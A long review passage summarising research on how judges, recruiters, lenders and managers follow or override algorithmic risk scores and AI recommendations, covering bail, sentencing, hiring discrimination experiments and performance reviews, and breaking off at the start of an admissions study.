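Most of the tools are simple. According to *Man and machine*, they mainly use older statistical methods rather than modern machine learning. A typical tool adds up points for things like age, earlier convictions and missed court dates, then sorts the totals into a few levels. One systematic review that *Man and machine* cites rated pretrial tools between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect sorting. The scores are better than chance, but a judge who knows more about the case could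 still improve on them.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, staff in the clerk's office calculate the Public Safety Assessment's risk scores from online records (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The judge receives a printout with the scores, a recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history. The judge also has a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes add details about the defendant's job and family.

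In Kentucky in the early 2010s, a court officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of a person's arrival in jail, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The officer could mention a risk level of low, moderate or high. Kentucky later added recommendations. A judge could override one with a reason as short as "flight risk" (Albright, 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*).

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where the judge gets a written report. The report contains a recommendation to release or detain and two risk scores, each from one to six, for missing court and for a new arrest. It also lists facts that the algorithm does not use, such as race, home address and a detailed description of the charges. Judges generally decide from the report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than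 five minutes and which the defendant joins by video from jail.

### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

A judge who departs from the algorithm's recommendation may have information that the algorithm lacks, or may be making a mistake. The selective labels problem makes it hard to tell which, because misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) can be observed only among people the judge releases.

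Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or get arrested again. To see whether the algorithm would have chosen better, we would need the same count for the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. But the judge jailed some of those low-scoring defendants, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. It is risky to assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores, because the judge may have jailed them for good reasons that the score does not capture.

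Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's rota. About 60 judges took turns on shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random, and each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone whose score fell below a given cutoff, so their results nearly show how that whole group behaves when free. For each cutoff, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then fitted a straight line to the points and read off the misconduct rate at 100% release.

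This gave them the misconduct rate that the algorithm would have produced at any release rate, which they compared with each judge's own record:

effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm's designers but ranks people's risk in the same order as the algorithm scores zero. A positive score means the judge ranked people less accurately than the algorithm. Unlike a count of overrides, the comparison therefore separates skill from tolerance for risk.

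The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The researchers classified decisions by whether the defendant was actually released, so they counted bail the defendant could not pay as detention. Some of the apparent overrides towards detention may therefore have been cases where the judge expected the defendant to be able to afford bail.

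On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90% and 10% figures in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* accepted.

The claim about chance makes sense because the people the judges jailed appear to have been safer, on average, than those they released. Among those released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, a rough calculation implies that only about 9% of the jailed group would have missed court or been rearrested.

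The 9% figure is sensitive to small errors. If the true rate for everyone were one percentage point higher, which is well within the margin of error, the jailed group's rate would be about 15%, hardly different from the released group's. The share of judges who did worse than chance is also uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 42% to 97%. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is firmer. The plausible range for that share starts at about 78%, and the finding held up when the researchers relied less on the straight line. Without the random assignment, though, the share of underperforming judges could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what is assumed about the jailed defendants.

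The judges may have had goals other than minimising missed court dates and arrests, although the law in this city allows them to consider nothing else. They may also have cared more about violence than about missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis twice, first counting only violent arrests and then weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. With this weighting, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The researchers also analysed defendants separately by race, age, education level and charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. If the judges were pursuing some other goal, they were pursuing it in all of these groups.

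### What the better judges did differently

A judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after the researchers allowed for statistical noise, so the gap between judges was not just luck. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to say with confidence which ones belonged to the best 10%. Angelova and colleagues studied differences in behaviour by splitting the judges into a stronger group, whose misconduct rate averaged 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and a weaker group, whose rate averaged 3.5 points above it.

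The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for people with similar scores and criminal records, so the stronger judges were not simply deferring to it more. The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts the algorithm had, and the two models performed almost identically. The stronger judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the stronger judges made good use of information the algorithm lacked and the weaker judges used such information badly.

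Weaker judges were less likely than stronger ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more likely to release people whose written reports noted aggravating factors or violence against an adult, which did predict misconduct. They also set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often, and did especially badly when they used it. Stronger judges more often ordered supervision before trial, or drug and alcohol conditions. These orders may prevent misconduct, so some of the stronger judges' advantage may come from reducing risk rather than judging it better.

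Judges sometimes handled the case of someone whom police had arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while free before trial, usually after a different judge had released them. Over the next four shifts, weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer people in unrelated cases, a change those defendants could never anticipate. Stronger judges barely changed. Release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift, and misconduct did not measurably fall.

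The extra detentions mostly affected non-white defendants. Across all judges, the release rate after a murder case fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Two people with the same record and the same score could therefore get different results because one came to court a day after a murder case. The algorithm's recommendation did not change in those days, so both the inconsistency and the disparity came from the judges' overrides.

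Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, those in the weaker group put more weight on defendants' race when deciding on cash bail, while those in the stronger group put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money. Years of experience, political party and having a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but with only 62 judges, that result could depend on a few people.

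About a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants who were equally likely to misbehave, and the more accurate judges tended to be among them. To keep the benefits of human review, a court would therefore do better to find out what these judges know, for example by giving all judges regular feedback on the people they released, than to change the number of overrides.

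### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Angelova and colleagues had no cases in which judges worked without the algorithm, so they could not tell whether seeing it had helped. The trial in Dane County tested this. The clerk's office numbered cases in the order they arrived, and judges received the risk tool's printout only when the number ended in an even digit. The two groups of cases therefore had no systematic difference other than the printout.

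Imai and colleagues analysed the first 1,891 cases, with a year of follow-up for each. The printout made almost no difference to the overall results. The judge released defendants on a signature, without cash bail, in 74.8% of cases where the judge had no printout and 74.4% of cases where the judge had one. Defendants in the two groups also missed court and committed new crimes at similar rates.

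Some decisions changed even though the total stayed steady. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who studied a slightly updated version of the same data, found that the judge agreed with the tool's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. But these changes did not make the decisions measurably more accurate.

Measuring accuracy required working around the same missing information that Angelova's team faced. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 defendants, the same unknown number would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. The judge releases 60 of those people in the first group and 63 in the second. Whatever the unknown number is, three fewer people in the second group faced cash bail needlessly. Random assignment makes the two unknown numbers equal on average, so they cancel out, and the difference in errors can be calculated without knowing the total.

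Seeing the risk score may have made the judge more lenient toward women relative to men. In Imai and colleagues' data, the share of women released on a signature was 79% without the score and 84% with it, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. The tool does not use gender, so any widening of the gap came from how the judge responded to the score. The researchers found no substantial effect on racial gaps, and they call the evidence on gender only suggestive because just 400 of the defendants were women.

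Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. The tool never set bail alone in the trial, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits on its error rate. Even so, the tool would clearly have required cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did. There was generally no clear difference in how often they would make the opposite error, releasing someone on a signature who then commits a crime. Llama 3, now an old language model, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts.

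Whether the tool was worse than the judge overall depends on how harmful each type of error is. The judge's decisions were clearly better if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as harmful as a release that leads to a new crime. At the lower ratios the researchers tried, the data did not show which was better.

These cases are only about 40% of those enrolled in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings. The main text of their paper also doesn't give the number of judges or report results for individual judges. It describes "the same human judge" deciding cases with and without the printout. If only one or very few judges made the decisions, the lack of any effect could reflect their habits, and less careful judges might have benefited from the same tool.

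### Why the two studies disagree

Angelova and colleagues found that an algorithm would do better than most judges, but the Dane County trial found that a tool would do worse than the judge. Much of the conflict comes from where each study set the cutoff. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm choose whom to release but held it to each judge's release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Dane County tool's recommendations as they stood, comparing them with decisions the judge made without seeing them. The recommendations were stricter than the judge's decisions. In 20.7% of these cases, the judge released the defendant on a signature but the tool would have required cash bail. The opposite disagreement was about half as common. Following the tool would have raised the share of people facing cash bail from about a quarter to more than a third.

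A tool can rank people better than a judge and still make more mistakes because its cutoff is too strict. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, 250 would commit a new crime if released on a signature.

| Who decides | Cash bail | Needless cash bail | Released, then offended | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 175 | 175 | 350 |
| Tool, with its own cutoff | 360 | 240 | 130 | 370 |
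| Tool, at the judge's rate | 250 | 160 | 160 | 320 |

The trial made the kind of comparison in the second row, and Angelova's team made the kind in the third. Both results could come from the same tool in the same court. If they do, the court should change the cutoff before deciding whether to trust the judge or the tool.

The judges also had different information. Those in the mid-Atlantic city mostly decided from a written report, before a brief hearing where the prosecutor was almost never present and defence lawyers offered little. The Dane County judge had the police officer's account and sometimes heard from both lawyers about the defendant's circumstances. Overrides are more likely to be right when the reviewer knows things the algorithm does not.

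Differences between judges matter too. Angelova's results come from 62 judges, about one in ten of whom beat the algorithm, so a trial with very few judges might by chance have included good ones. The tools and the outcomes counted as failure also differed between the studies.

The trial is better evidence on whether showing a judge this score improves decisions, because assignment by case number leaves little room for other explanations. Neither study observed the algorithm deciding alone, so both had to estimate whether it would beat the judge. Angelova's mid-Atlantic study extrapolates beyond most of its data, and the trial's estimate is a range that is often too wide to settle the question. Angelova's study does show convincingly that judges differ in how well they use the same tool, which the trial could not examine.

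### Sentencing in Virginia

Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had one lawful goal, so a bad prediction was a mistake. Sentencing judges can also consider how much punishment a person deserves, which makes their overrides harder to assess. In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for two groups of offenders. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, a low score led to a recommendation against jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence.

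Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to risk scores but systematically departed from the recommendations. Public safety did not detectably improve, and imprisonment did not fall.

An earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), measures the score's influence by comparing nonviolent offenders just below the cutoff, who got a recommendation to avoid jail, with those just above it, who did not. The two groups were otherwise nearly alike, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff shows the effect of the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges followed the recommendation for fewer than half of the people it covered.

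Many of the departures concerned age. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. In the 2019 version, adopting the tool raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation, so overrides spared many young people from jail or prison. A judge who overrides the tool because they consider a 19-year-old less culpable has not necessarily misjudged the risk, though an evaluation based only on reoffending would count many of these decisions as errors.

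Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research, including research on bail, may therefore have overestimated how often judges make bad predictions. This is a fair challenge to Angelova's study, since a reluctance to jail teenagers could make a judge look unskilled at prediction. But the study found similar results when it compared defendants of similar age, so leniency towards the young explains at most a small part of its findings.

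The racial differences in how judges used the scores are harder to defend. The 2019 version found no evidence that the tool had widened racial gaps statewide, but could not rule out a moderate increase. The gaps did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores. Part of that increase arose because Black defendants had higher scores on average. The rest arose because judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. This is selective adherence, and it resembles what Green and Chen saw among their online volunteers.

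In the published version of the sentencing study, race and age were among the predictors of departures from the algorithm's advice. According to *Man and machine*, the departures linked to race meant longer sentences for Black defendants. This does not by itself prove bias, but age and race need to be considered separately, because courts openly justify leniency toward young defendants, while no court would defend giving a Black defendant less benefit from the same score.

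The two versions emphasize different effects of strictly following the recommendations. The 2019 abstract stressed that this would have led to much more imprisonment of people under 23 and perhaps slightly larger racial gaps. The 2024 abstract also reports a benefit, less imprisonment overall, and *Man and machine* adds that reoffending would have risen slightly. Virginia had adopted the nonviolent tool to send fewer low-risk people to jail, so the judges' overrides partly defeated its purpose, but they also protected young people from the increase in imprisonment.

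### Recommendations and blame

Some of Virginia's results suggest that judges also consider the consequences for themselves. In interviews, many judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. A newspaper may report the first mistake, but the second goes unnoticed because a person in prison can't show that they would have behaved.

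The rules for Virginia's sex-offender risk tool allowed only for longer sentences, but sentences for sex offenders fell after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically when they showed leniency they might otherwise have avoided. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s, but they did not test it directly.

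Albright found a better test in Kentucky. From March 2011, the state used a points system to predict which defendants would miss court or get arrested again. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no cash bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for those at high risk. The scoring method stayed the same.

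If recommendations only inform judges, this one should not have affected judges who already knew the risk level. If they also protect judges from blame, it should have made decisions without cash bail more common for people at low and moderate risk. Albright analyzed about 131,000 bail decisions and found that decisions without cash bail were about 50% more common for these people than changes in high-risk cases would predict.

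Part of that increase came from the law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which had been optional before. To measure how often judges had already been using the level, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The results suggested that they had used it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised the rate of decisions without cash bail by 30% to 40% for people near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

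In a second check, Albright looked at people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from a "low risk" label, but the share of decisions without cash bail still rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright also left out offences for which the same law directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, since that change would have altered the mix of people coming before the judges.

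According to the explanation based on blame, a recommendation can change a judge's decision by reducing the criticism the judge expects, even if the judge's estimate of the risk stays the same. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that a defendant will get into trouble if released without cash bail, and that the resulting criticism would do the judge 10 units of harm. The expected harm from leniency is two units. If the expected harm from cash bail is 1.5 units, the judge will choose cash bail. Now suppose a law recommends leniency. The judge can point to the law if something goes wrong, which cuts the harm from criticism to six units. The expected harm from leniency falls to 1.2 units, so the judge chooses leniency.

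The model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, by Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess, covers the opposite situation, in which departing from a recommendation makes a mistake more costly. Let *c* be the cost of detaining someone harmless, *d* the cost of releasing someone who gets into trouble, and *e* the extra cost to the judge if that release went against a recommendation to detain. The judge then releases the defendant only if

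estimated risk ≤ *c* ÷ (*c* + *d* + *e*)

With *c* = 1, *d* = 3 and *e* = 0, the judge releases anyone whose risk is 25% or less. If *e* = 2, the limit drops to about 17%. A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 20% after considering the recommendation would therefore release the defendant if *e* = 0 but jail them if *e* = 2.

McLaughlin and Spiess also allow for an extra penalty when a judge detains a harmless person against a recommendation to release. In bail cases this penalty is probably small, because nobody can find out that the person was harmless. Albright's version, in which following a recommendation reduces the blame for a visible mistake, fits Kentucky better.

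The model also suggests some remedies. If judges are afraid to override recommendations to detain, the tool should make fewer of them. It could also give no recommendation when it is least certain. The judge could then infer that the risk is neither clearly high nor clearly low, and would be free to use what they know. Withholding a numerical risk score, by contrast, discards useful information, so it improves decisions only if fear of blame is distorting them enough to outweigh that loss. Kentucky's legislature set a cutoff that made the recommendation a major change in policy as well as a forecast. Before the law, judges had granted release without cash bail in only 32% of cases, but the recommendation covered 90%. To match existing practice, the state would have had to set the cutoff at a score of about 4 instead of 14.

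Albright's study is strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without changing the prediction, but weaker evidence that concern about blame was the reason. Judges may have followed the law because they thought the legislature was entitled to set policy, or because it was easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. The support for the blame explanation is anecdotal. Albright cites New York judges who said in court that the law had forced them to release people, and a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Critics pointed out that the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

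Fear of blame might also explain why weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city became harsher after a violent case. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright points out that such a case may also make the public less forgiving of lenient judges, who would then face more blame for the next mistake. Both explanations imply a temporary increase in detention, so they are hard to tell apart using the data.

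Fear of blame cannot be the only influence on judges, however, or they would rarely override advice to be strict. Judges in that city released more than half of the people whom the algorithm recommended detaining, which is the decision that exposes a judge to the most blame. The Dane County judge also regularly released people on a signature when the recommendation was cash bail. Fear of blame seems more likely to tip close cases, and its direction depends on the recommendation, because leniency is riskier for the judge after advice to detain and safer after advice to release.

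### Do judges rely too much on scores?

In *Man and machine*, Arthur Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi review research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole. They find no sign that judges use the scores as a mental shortcut, and conclude that the tools have had modest effects at most. They point to the high override rates in Virginia, Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city, and to the trial's lack of effect on accuracy. They also note that the influence of Virginia's scores declined over time, whereas it would have risen if judges had grown more dependent on them. Stevenson and Doleac suggested in 2019 that judges had not found the scores useful.

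The review is useful evidence against the idea that officials will rubber-stamp whatever a computer recommends. Unlike the students in the flight simulator, these judges had other information about each case, were used to deciding for themselves, and had a tool whose limits were easy to see. Their overrides could still be poor, and the mid-Atlantic results suggest that many judges would have done better by trusting the algorithm more.

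Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature exhaustively, and most of their evidence comes from a few American tools. They warn that other technology might have different effects. Their review also leaves out Albright's study of Kentucky, where a recommendation had a large effect. A state law backed that recommendation, which may be why it influenced judges much more than the printed risk score did in Dane County.

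High override rates are also limited evidence against over-reliance, because a judge can reject many good recommendations while accepting most of the bad ones. The clearest test is how judges respond when the advice is wrong. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended by sentencing guidelines. Recommendations that were mistakenly high led to longer sentences, and those that were mistakenly low led to shorter ones. These were human arithmetic errors rather than a computer's predictions, but they show that judges with full authority to depart from a recommendation do not always notice when it is wrong.

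## Recruiters, lenders and managers who review AI recommendations

Employers, like bail courts, need to know whether people who depart from a score know something it missed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), an early study of this question, examined 15 firms that had begun testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could still hire someone with a lower rating over someone with a higher one. When applicant pools were similar, managers who frequently did this hired workers who stayed for less time, on average, than those hired by managers who rarely did. If these managers had been acting on real strengths they noticed in person, their hires should have stayed at least as long.

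Hoffman, Kahn and Li concluded that managers often overrule a test out of bias or error, much as Angelova and colleagues later found with judges. But how long people stay in a job does not show whether overrides favour men over women, or one nationality over another. Later studies have examined this kind of favouritism directly.

### An experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The researchers first collected data from 528 real people in Italy and Germany, who would serve as the applicants. In February 2023, these people spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also decided how much of a loan they would repay. If someone lent them 100 points, the loan would grow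 to 300, and they could return any amount from 0 to 300. On average, they got 61 sums right and chose to return 108 points.

The researchers used these results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI predicted performance from age, education, income, a short interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI used the same facts except gender and nationality. This made it neutral only in a limited sense, because facts such as income can still differ between men and women.

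In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and retail banking reviewed these applicants. The researchers assigned each of them to work with no AI, the fair AI or the generic AI. Each reviewer saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one person from each pair to hire or lend to. Most pairs differed in either gender or nationality. Every reviewer saw all six facts about each applicant, and those with an AI also saw its grades. The researchers told the generic AI's users that it used gender and nationality and could lead them to discriminate.

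Each reviewer's bonus depended on one of their choices. A recruiter received four points for every sum the chosen applicant had got right, minus a wage of 100 points. A recruiter whose hire got 60 sums right therefore earned 140 points, or about €6 at €4.30 per 100 points. A lender received whatever the chosen applicant had decided to return.

| Group | Reviewers | Women compared with men | Italians compared with Germans |
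|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | Reviewers favoured women | German reviewers favoured Germans; Italian reviewers showed little preference |
| Fair AI | 474 | No clear preference | Much the same as without AI |
| Generic AI | 477 | The preference for women shrank or reversed | Reviewers favoured Germans more strongly |

Without AI, a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man. The estimates for nationality imply that German reviewers would choose an Italian over a similar German roughly 44% of the time, while Italian reviewers would choose the Italian about 51% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues chart the effects in the two AI groups without giving numbers, so the table gives only their direction.

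The generic AI's effect on women is less certain than its effect on Italians. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, describes discrimination against men turning into discrimination against women. But the detailed results in the longer report show a weaker preference for women overall, with a reversal among male reviewers. When the researchers examined the AI's grades for each fact separately, the grade for gender had only a marginal influence on choices, while the grade for nationality clearly shifted them towards Germans.

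### How reviewers passed on one bias and restored another

The reviewers largely ignored both the fair AI and the generic one. Even when the AI's grades differed by the most the experiment allowed, they chose the applicant it preferred only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, emphasises this last finding, which could wrongly suggest that the reviewers usually followed both systems.

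An AI can pass on bias even when it influences reviewers only weakly. Suppose a German reviewer without AI would choose a German over a similar Italian 56% of the time. The fair AI ignores nationality, so the figure stays at 56% and the final decisions are still biased. Now suppose the generic AI's grade adds four percentage points to each reviewer's chance of choosing the German. The German reviewer now does so 60% of the time, which combines the reviewer's own bias with the AI's. An Italian reviewer who had no preference does so 54% of the time, which passes on the AI's bias.

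The results fit this explanation fairly well. Before the task, reviewers stated which kinds of applicants they preferred, and those preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups. Overrides can therefore look like selective adherence even if reviewers give the AI's advice no extra weight when they like it, because they agree with the AI more often when its recommendations match their preferences.

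Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether better information can help a prejudiced reviewer discriminate more precisely, a less obvious danger that the economist T. A. Khan had described. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, but the reviewer will hire the man unless the woman is at least two points better. An accurate and unbiased AI reveals the true values, so the man gets the job. Without the AI, the reviewer might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The experiment found no sign of this effect, which is mildly reassuring, but the participants mostly ignored the AI and so could not have used it to discriminate more precisely.

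Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by the generic AI, based on a comparison of people who had the AI with people who did not. The outcomes would probably have been much more skewed if the generic AI had made every decision alone, since reviewers rejected so many of its recommendations. But deciding at random would also have removed the AI's bias, while losing all of its accuracy.

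Without AI, the reviewers' choices were not significantly different from random selection. Recruiters chose people who had managed 59 sums on average, and lenders chose people who had returned 109 points. Access to AI did not help. Recruiters with the generic AI chose people who had managed 60 sums on average, but following its advice would have raised the average to 65. For lenders, following its advice would have raised repayment from 110 points to 120.

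These missed gains may be exaggerated. The applicants came from the same 528 people whose results were used to train the AI, which gave it an unusual advantage. The stakes were also tiny. Following every recommendation would have earned a recruiter about 84 cents more and a lender about 43 cents more. Staff at a bank that tracks unpaid loans might decide more carefully, or they might defer more to the software.

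Warning people that a system discriminates did not lower their opinion of it. Reviewers who used the generic AI rated it no less fair than other reviewers rated the fair AI. How much reviewers said they had relied on the AI also did not predict how often they had followed it. Employers may therefore learn very little by asking reviewers whether they were independent.

The researchers later interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. Most liked using AI at work, but thought they were better than AI at judging individual circumstances and qualities such as interview performance. Some accepted discriminatory recommendations if these served their company's strategy. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." The volunteers wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had worked out. The interviews suggest that some reviewers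 see their job as protecting the employer's interests, so an employer that wants them to prevent discrimination has to tell them so. Thirteen people are too few to show how common these views are.

### More balanced candidate lists at Jobindex

Evidence from Denmark looks much better for human review. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contact 15 to 25 people about each vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first given them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can check or skip. The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Recruiters checked the list for 37,070 of them and skipped it for the other 21,695.

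Kaya and Bogers measure gender balance with a ratio:

fairness ratio = share of available women selected ÷ share of available men selected

A ratio of 1 means that women and men are equally likely to be selected. If recruiters contact 10% of the men in the database and 8% of the women, the ratio is 0.8. The researchers call the measure conditional demographic parity because it can compare people within a chosen group, such as those qualified for a job, but for their main results the group was everyone whose CV was online that month.

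| Candidates | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top suggestions, with no human review | 0.699 |
| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| People contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.854 |
| – those picked from the list | 0.791 |
| – those found in later manual searches | 0.876 |

AI and recruiters together produced the most balanced set of contacts. Kaya and Bogers report that the advantage over recruiters working alone was statistically significant. They give the difference as 0.063 in the text, but the ratios in their table imply 0.041.

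However, recruiters chose which lists to check partly by a job's industry and how hard it seemed, so the jobs they checked might have attracted more balanced candidates anyway. The AI's lists can help test this because it produced one for every vacancy, whether or not anyone used it. The full lists had an average ratio of 0.659 in jobs where recruiters checked them and 0.642 across all jobs, which implies about 0.61 in jobs where recruiters skipped them. The same calculation for the AI's top suggestions gives 0.71 in checked jobs and about 0.68 in skipped ones. These gaps of roughly 0.03 to 0.05 existed before any recruiter made a choice, so differences between the jobs could explain most or all of the recruiters' 0.041 advantage.

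The evidence that recruiters improved on the AI is firmer, because it compares the two on the same vacancies. In the jobs where recruiters checked the AI's list, the people they contacted from it had a ratio of 0.791, compared with 0.659 for the whole list and 0.710 for its top suggestions. They still contacted a less balanced group from the list than they found in their own searches, so some of the AI's imbalance remained.

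Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photographs, dates of birth and gender from recruiters. A recruiter who preferred men therefore could not act on that preference directly, although a CV may contain clues to gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have sought a diverse shortlist, consciously or not. Doing so deliberately would be hard without knowing which candidates were women. The AI may also have learned biases from a period when recruiters could see names and photographs, and recruiters may have stopped reproducing those biases once they could no longer see them.

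The ratio does not measure whether recruiters contacted the right people. Vacancies for electricians usually attract more men than women, and a database-wide comparison counts that as imbalance. When the researchers compared only people whose CVs belonged to the same job category, women were still less likely than men to be contacted in about 85% of the 87 categories. The ratio was 0.59 among electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where women made up 64% of the CVs. The researchers did not adjust these comparisons for individual qualifications or report how they varied with use of the AI.

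Jobindex does not know who eventually got the jobs, but it does know how people responded when recruiters contacted them. More balanced lists drew slightly more positive replies, though the relationship was almost negligible, so balance did not appear to reduce candidates' interest. Recruiters also showed little of the inconsistency that Angelova and colleagues found among judges, since differences between recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance. Kaya and Bogers suggest this may be because all recruiters used the same search system.

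### Managers who reject bad news

Unlike a Jobindex recruiter, who writes to strangers, a manager who reviews an employee's performance has to keep working with that person, which makes some recommendations more awkward to accept than others. Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys tested this with 242 experienced managers, and UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes the results.

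Each manager evaluated a hypothetical employee using an algorithm that scored the employee's customer relationships. The algorithm recommended a high rating to some managers and a low rating to others. About 60% of the first group used it, compared with about 42% of the second. Further analysis linked the reluctance to use low ratings to worries about damaging the relationship with the employee, not to a belief that the algorithm was technically flawed.

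Suppose a firm's algorithm gives 100 employees a high rating and another 100 a low one. At those rates, managers would replace the algorithm's rating with their own for 40 of the first group and 58 of the second. If managers tend to be lenient, average ratings will rise even though the algorithm has not changed. The account does not report whether managers protected some groups of employees more than others. But if managers are closer to people like themselves, leniency meant to avoid a quarrel could also create a disparity between groups.

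Unlike the judges in the previous section, who had reason to fear blame for being too lenient, these managers had reason to fear the consequences of being too strict. A reviewer's decision depends partly on whom it will upset and whether that person can cause trouble for the reviewer.

Lin, Cheng and Humphreys also tried giving managers more control. Letting them adjust the final score did not make them more willing to use a low rating. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, by contrast, the right to adjust made people somewhat more likely to choose an algorithm, but those participants had no relationship to protect. Letting managers change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback raised use of the low rating to 63%, about the same as for the high rating. The researchers attribute this to managers feeling that they understood the calculation.

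This result is promising for acceptance, but it isn't yet evidence of better ratings. Managers who can change the weights may also change the ratings, and a manager could choose weights that raise a favourite's rating. A firm would need to record changes to the weights and check later whether they made ratings more accurate.

### Admissions officers and an arbitrary score

Arbitrary differences between models may also affect reviewers' decisions. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give the same person different scores, because small choices in how developers build them affect individual predictions. If reviewers follow whichever score they see, someone's prospects may depend on the developers' choices.

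*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a selective American university during its 2022 admissions cycle. The researchers trained two models to predict admission, one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10. The models performed similarly overall but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

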